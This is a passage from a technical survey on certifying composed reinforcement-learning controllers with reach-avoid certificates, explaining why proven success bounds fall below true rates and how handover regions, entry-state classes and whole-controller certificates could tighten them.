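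| Meng and colleagues, walking robot | 29 state variables | timed subgoals within 200 steps | 62%, measured |
| Zoellner and colleagues, CALVIN | camera images, simulator state | several manipulation steps | 94%, measured |

Researchers have applied uncertified methods to systems with many more state variables, to camera images and to longer tasks under a single policy. The racing car is the exception among the certified systems, but its proof holds only without noise. None of the uncertified methods ran on the certified tasks, so the table can't show how much requiring a certificate reduces success on any one task. The number of state variables is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. For example, ACQL's policy for the walking robot only chose among four directions, and separately trained policies moved the legs.

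### What a composed guarantee would require

To multiply bounds for their subtasks, these methods would have to supply different premises of the composition theorem.

GenZ-LTL comes closest in form, since each subgoal is already a reach-avoid task and the policy ignores later subgoals. But it has no entry sets, no known model and no bound that holds from every start. ZoneEnv places its zones at random, so a uniform bound would have to cover every permitted layout, and the designer would have to exclude those in which forbidden zones surround the target. DeepLTL has the same gaps, and its policy may also approach A differently depending on whether B or C comes next. A certificate for reaching A when B is next would therefore not cover reaching A when C is next.

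ACQL's automaton already identifies the states to avoid at each stage, but the method still needs entry sets, a model of the robot and its noise, and a bound that holds from every entry state. TGPO has explicit equations for four of its five systems, so for those four it mainly lacks that bound. Its policy also depends on the schedule and the time, so the entry sets would have to include both.

Zoellner and colleagues' controller satisfies none of the three premises. Each behaviour ends when the labels change, and the next behaviour may not work from the state reached. A proof would also need to model how the arm moves objects and how the scene appears to the cameras, and to account for the random proposals.

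The value networks from the reinforcement learning methods could serve as candidate certificates. Let W be a bounded function that is at most 1 in the target and at most 0 in unsafe states. Suppose that everywhere else W(s) is at most γ times its expected value after one step. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that W(s) is at most the expected value of γ^T, where T is the arrival time and failed runs count as 0. W(s) is therefore at most the success probability. A verifier would have to check the inequality at every state, which again requires a model. The discount also makes the bound weak for long tasks. If a task takes at least 300 steps and γ is 0.99, the bound can't exceed 0.05, even for a policy that never fails.

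## Why the certified probability falls below the true one

Žikelić and colleagues proved that their assembled nine-room controller succeeds with probability at least 33%. They also plotted sample runs of its three sub-policies, and none touched a wall. These findings are compatible because 33% is only a lower bound. Conservatism is the gap between a controller's true success probability in the model and the proven lower bound. A designer who needs 95% can't use a bound of 33%, however well the controller works, and so has to find out where the gap arises.

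### Differences with other causes

Conservatism is the gap between the certified and true probabilities of the same event, for the same controller, model and starting state. Some published pairs of numbers differ for reasons other than conservatism.

Discounting is one reason the certified probability falls below the true one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run that reaches the goal after 133 steps counts for only 0.26 instead of 1. This alone would explain why Delgrange and colleagues measured a value of 0.234 in ViZDoom when the success rate was 0.893.

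An inaccurate model usually has the opposite effect. If the real floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the proven bound may lie above the robot's true success probability. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) addresses the mismatch between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. It bounds the difference between their next states by a function γ of the state and action, and adds the interval from −γ to γ to the simple model. The controller then has to work for every value in the interval, which makes the guarantee more conservative but protects it against the mismatch. However, the interval covers only the simulator's average next state, and only with a stated probability. The resulting guarantee is for the expected trajectory, which can run down the middle of a corridor even if the robot drifts into the left and right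 walls equally often.

A certified bound can also fall below a measured success rate because the bound holds from the worst permitted start, while the measured rate is usually an average over starts. At the beginning of a task, this difference doesn't make the bound conservative, because the specification is defined for the worst case. At a handover, the previous sub-policy determines where the next one starts, so assuming the worst entry state makes the bound conservative.

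### Slack inside a single certificate

Some certificates give a probability below the true one because of the conditions they impose. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several sets of conditions. One set combines a function that shows the system stays safe forever with another that shows progress towards the target. If the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded, every run eventually leaves the safe set, so this method can prove only a probability of zero, even when many runs reach the target first. RASMs don't require safety after the system reaches the target, but they assume a region that the system never leaves. If no such region exists, the proof has to treat leaving the chosen region as a failure.

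Under other conditions, a suitable function exists for every probability below the true one when there is a single starting state, but it still has to be found. Cao and colleagues searched for certificates for a noisy predator-prey model. They proved a success probability of 0.85 with polynomials of degree 10 and 0.90 with polynomials of degree 12. With small neural networks, trained for at most ten rounds under the same conditions, they proved no bound. The system was the same each time, so the difference came entirely from the search.

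Verification widens the gap further. The verifier checks only grid points, so it requires V to fall by some margin m instead of by any positive amount. If V falls by at least m per step everywhere outside the target, the run has to end within 1/m steps on average, as with ε in the RASM proof. For a subtask that fails with probability F and takes T steps on average, an ideal V proves a failure probability of at most F/(1 − mT). Up to scaling, this V is the failure probability from each state plus a small multiple of the expected remaining time.

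In the corridor described earlier, F is 1/1025 and T is about 8.3, so a margin of 0.01 still allows a bound of 0.9989. The function 2^(x−5) gives a bound of only 0.969, so nearly all of the slack comes from the function's shape rather than from the margin. For a subtask of 50 steps, the same margin would double the failure bound, and at 100 steps or more no certificate would exist.

#### A ceiling in the nine rooms

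Training keeps the Lipschitz constant of V small to reduce the margin, but a small constant also limits how much V can increase between the entry set and a wall. In the nine rooms, Žikelić and colleagues observed constants of at most 5. At a wall 0.4 from the entry set, V is therefore at most 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, so the bound 1 − 1/λ is at most 0.67.

The published edge bounds run from 0.58 to 0.75. The extra factor in the multiplicative bound, or a slightly more distant wall, could explain the values above 0.67. Three edges at the 0.67 ceiling have a product of 0.30, close to the published 0.33. This calculation is not in the paper and depends on the exact position of the walls. It suggests that most of the nine-room gap comes from the edge certificates, because even a sub-policy that never touched a wall would have the same ceiling.

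The logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues can remove much of this slack. They raised the bounds for single tasks from 80% to 99.9999%. The same increase on each of three edges would raise the product from 0.51 to 0.999997. Engineers can also avoid the Lipschitz margin by checking V with a solver for arithmetic formulas, or with branch-and-bound, which repeatedly splits the regions where its estimates are too loose.

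### Slack added by composition

Multiplying the edges' bounds gives the exact probability if each bound is exact and every entry state has the same chance of success. Otherwise, the gaps between the bounds and the true values compound. If every edge's bound is 90% of the true value, the bound for ten edges is about 35% of the true value.

Composition also lowers the certified probability, because the product leaves out retries and detours and because the handover regions are fixed in advance. In the nine rooms, these regions are squares of side 0.2, and a run that stops just outside one counts as unfinished, even though the next sub-policy might succeed from there.

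With statistical guarantees, dividing the permitted error among components lowers the bound further. If ten components each complete 46 test runs without a failure and share a permitted error of 1% equally, each bound is 0.861 and their product is 0.22, whereas 46 failure-free runs of the complete chain give 0.904. Dividing the error explains only part of this difference, since ten separate bounds at 99% confidence would still multiply to 0.37. The rest arises because each bound allows for an unusually lucky sample, so multiplying them allows for ten lucky samples at once, which is very unlikely.

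Reusing the same samples for design and testing also lowers the certified probability. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) computes a controller from sampled scenarios and bounds the probability that a new scenario violates the solution. The bound is 0.851 with 10 scenarios and, at 99% confidence, 0.046 with 500. If the controller had been fixed beforehand, 500 new runs without a failure would have given a bound of 0.009. This example concerns a single controller, but a designer who trains and tests each sub-policy on the same runs would get a similarly looser bound on every edge.

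### Measuring the gap in the nine rooms

The plotted runs are weak evidence about the size of the gap. Even ten complete runs would be informative, because a controller that succeeded only 33% of the time would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. But Žikelić and colleagues don't report how many runs they plotted or a measured success rate. They say that the trajectories never reach an unsafe area, which doesn't establish that each run passed through all three sub-policies and reached the target.

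A simulation could settle this with little computation. It would run the assembled controller 153 times from each of 25 starting points on a grid over the first square, with a generous time limit. If all 3,825 runs succeed, the success probability is at least 0.95 from every one of these points, with 99% joint confidence, and the gap at these points is at least 0.62. Extending the result to the points in between would need a further argument, for instance that the success probability changes slowly with the starting position.

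To find out where the gap arises, an engineer can also start each sub-policy from a grid of points in its entry square and record the lowest success rate. Suppose complete runs succeed 98% of the time and the lowest rates for the three edges multiply to 94%. Then the worst-case assumption about entry states accounts for four percentage points of the gap, and the certificates account for nearly all the rest.

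An upper bound on the success probability limits how far the certified probability can fall below the true one. Cao and colleagues point out that reversing the inequalities in one set of conditions gives such a bound. If the lower bound is 0.33, an upper bound of 0.40 would show that the controller is poor, but an upper bound of 0.99 would leave it unclear whether the controller is poor or the lower bound is loose.

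Delgrange and colleagues later reported predictions alongside measurements, as Neary and co-workers had for their labyrinths, but both sets of predictions are estimates, not certified lower bounds. None of the experiments described so far gives both a certified end-to-end bound below 1 and a measured success rate for the same composed controller.

### Two classes of entry state

The following example shows how much the worst entry state can cost when every other number is exact. Suppose each room has good and bad entry states. Good ones might be near the middle of a doorway and bad ones near its edge. The same sub-policy runs on each of three edges, with these probabilities:

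| Start of the subtask | Ends in a good state | Ends in a bad state | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Bad | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A method with a single entry set has to use the worst case. From a bad state, the sub-policy reaches some exit with probability 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90, so the bound for three edges is 0.90³ = 0.729.

Now keep track of the two classes, starting from a good state.

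1. After the first edge, the run is in a good state with probability 0.95 and in a bad one with probability 0.04.
2. After the second edge, it is in a good state with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.9345, and in a bad one with probability 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.042.
3. On the third edge, either kind of exit counts as success. The probability of success is 0.9345 × 0.99 + 0.042 × 0.90, or about 0.963.

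The simple product assumes that every subtask starts in a bad state, but most successful runs arrive in a good one. Tracking these two classes of state lowers the bound on failure from 27.1% to 3.7% with the same sub-policy. Even from a bad initial state, it gives a certified success probability of 0.869.

A designer can also get much of the gain by accepting only good states at each handover and counting bad exits as failures. The last column of the next table lists the number of certificates needed for a typical edge.

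| Method | Three edges | Ten edges | Certificates per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry set | 0.729 | 0.349 | 1 |
| Good states only | 0.893 | 0.624 | 1 |
| Two classes | 0.963 | 0.873 | 4 |

### Interval models

Certificates give only bounds on probabilities, so a planner that tracks classes needs a model that allows for uncertainty, such as an interval model, which is an MDP in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. The planner assumes the least favourable probabilities within these limits.

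In the example, two RASMs for good entry states are enough to fill in the first row. One shows that the run reaches a good exit with probability at least 0.95. It must treat the bad exits as unsafe, because the controller switches sub-policy there. The other shows that the run reaches some exit with probability at least 0.99, so the run fails with probability at most 0.01. To find the worst case, the planner assigns as much probability as possible to failure, then as much as possible to bad exits, and the rest to good ones. This gives 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95 again. Two more certificates, with bounds of 0.80 and 0.90, fill in the row for bad entry states.

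The planner works backwards from the target, computing each class's worst-case value and choosing the sub-policy that makes it highest. This calculation is quick because the model has only a few states per room, but training the certificates takes longer. At the four-hour limit per certificate used for nine rooms, four certificates could take 16 hours per edge, and m classes would need up to m² certificates. Wide intervals also bring back some conservatism, because the calculation may use a different worst case in every room, although no real system behaves in all these ways during one run.

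The planner of Delgrange and colleagues already separates entry states by the direction the robot came from. This lets it distinguish between doors, but because it uses the average value for each direction, it gives no guarantee about the worst state behind a door.

Engineers can also apply the idea to the whole state space by dividing it into small cells and computing a probability interval for each move between cells. This tracks far more detail at each handover, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

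### Choosing handover regions with the certificates

A larger handover region is easier to reach but harder to start the next subtask from. Suppose a square of side 0.1 gives bounds of 0.80 for arriving and 0.95 for the next subtask, a square of side 0.2 gives 0.90 and 0.92, and a square of side 0.4 gives 0.95 and 0.75. The products are 0.76, 0.83 and 0.71, so the middle square is best, but maximizing either bound alone would select one of the others. Trying all three sizes finds the best one but triples the work of certification.

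The next subtask's certificate can help identify a better region. The proof of the RASM bound starts from the value of V at the actual entry state x, so the failure probability from x is at most V(x)/λ. The usual bound of 1/λ is the worst case, where V(x) = 1. In the corridor, V is 1 at position 5 and 1/4 at position 3, so entering at position 3 instead of 5 lowers the failure bound from 1/32 to 1/128 without a new proof.

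A designer can therefore certify the last sub-policy first and use all states where its V is at most 1 as the handover region, whatever their shape. The levels of V also divide this region into entry classes. For example, states with V below 0.1 have a failure bound ten times lower than the worst states in the region. The designer then trains the previous sub-policy to reach these states.

This reverses the order of training in DiRL and CLAPS, which work outwards from the start. If several edges leave a room, the best region for certifying each may differ. The designer then has to use the overlap, which may be empty, or keep a separate region for each edge. Retraining a later sub-policy also changes the target of the earlier one. AutoSpec instead adjusts regions using sampled runs, which takes less computation but leaves the new regions without a certificate.

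### Certifying the assembled controller

After composition, an engineer can freeze all the sub-policies and look for one certificate for the complete controller. The state then includes the number of the current subtask. Let Wᵢ(x) be an upper bound on the probability that the rest of the task fails if subtask i is running in state x. For the last subtask, V(x)/λ is such a bound. For each earlier one, Wᵢ must satisfy three conditions:

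- It is nonnegative everywhere, and at least 1 on unsafe states.
- It falls slightly in expectation at every step until the run enters the exit set or Wᵢ reaches 1.
- At every exit state x, it is at least Wᵢ₊₁(x).

The probability that the whole task fails is at most the value of W₁ at the starting state, by the same argument as for a single RASM. The third condition compares the functions at each exit state separately, so the bound does not have to use the worst entry state's value for every entry state.

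In the example with two classes, W₃ is 0.01 for good states and 0.10 for bad ones. For a good state on the second edge, W₂ is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.0235, and the same calculation for a bad state gives 0.118. One more step gives W₁ = 0.037 for a good start, which is again a success probability of 0.963. (The example has no steps within an edge, so the slight fall plays no part.)

The number of grid points grows only in proportion to the number of edges, because one sub-policy runs at a time. But each certificate now depends on all the later ones, so the proof for an edge is no longer reusable in another task. If someone retrains the last sub-policy, every earlier certificate may need a new check.

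A longer task also increases the effect of the verification margin. With three subtasks of 25 steps each and a margin of 0.01, the formula above shows that the margin multiplies each subtask's failure bound by about 1.33. If one RASM with a starting value of 1 covers all 75 steps, the factor is 4. Certifying the whole controller with one RASM therefore helps when most of the slack comes from the handovers, but may loosen the bound when most of it comes from the grid.

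The failure to certify a single policy for the nine rooms shows little about whether a certificate for the three composed sub-policies would exceed 33%. Ivanov and co-workers come closer to this approach in their racing-car proof, where they check each segment with the complete controller.

### Whether a loose bound is useful

A loose bound is still a proven guarantee. Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't guarantee tight bounds, but argue that the results give confidence that it can find meaningful guarantees for composed policies. A designer who only has to choose between two routes may not need an accurate probability if the better route also gets the higher bound.

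Certified bounds can rank sub-policies in the wrong order. With a Lipschitz constant of 5, the bound 1 − 1/λ can be at most 0.67 for a wall 0.4 away and 0.80 for a wall 0.8 away. Two sub-policies that never fail would therefore get different bounds if their rooms had different widths, and an imperfect sub-policy in a wide room could rank above a perfect one in a narrow room. Rankings are more trustworthy when the designs have similar geometry and the verifier spends the same effort on each, and a small simulation can check the order.

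For deployment, the bound has to reach the required probability. If a regulator asks for 95%, a proven bound of 33% is insufficient, even if a plot shows no wall contacts. But the low bound doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. The designer can tighten the proof or use test runs instead, which give a statistical guarantee with its own assumptions.

Optimising for a high bound can also change the controller. The Lipschitz penalty of Žikelić and colleagues applies to the policy as well as to V. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is 2, the robot has to move a distance of 1, the width of a room, before its command can change from full speed right to full speed left. This may prevent a sharp correction near a wall, or it may smooth an erratic policy and make it safer. An engineer can check whether the change helps or hurts by measuring the success rate before and after certification.

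Suppose the original policy succeeds in 99% of test runs but has no certificate, while the adjusted policy succeeds in 97% and has a proven lower bound of 95% on its probability of success. The adjusted policy probably fails more often, but its guarantee holds for every permitted starting state in the model.
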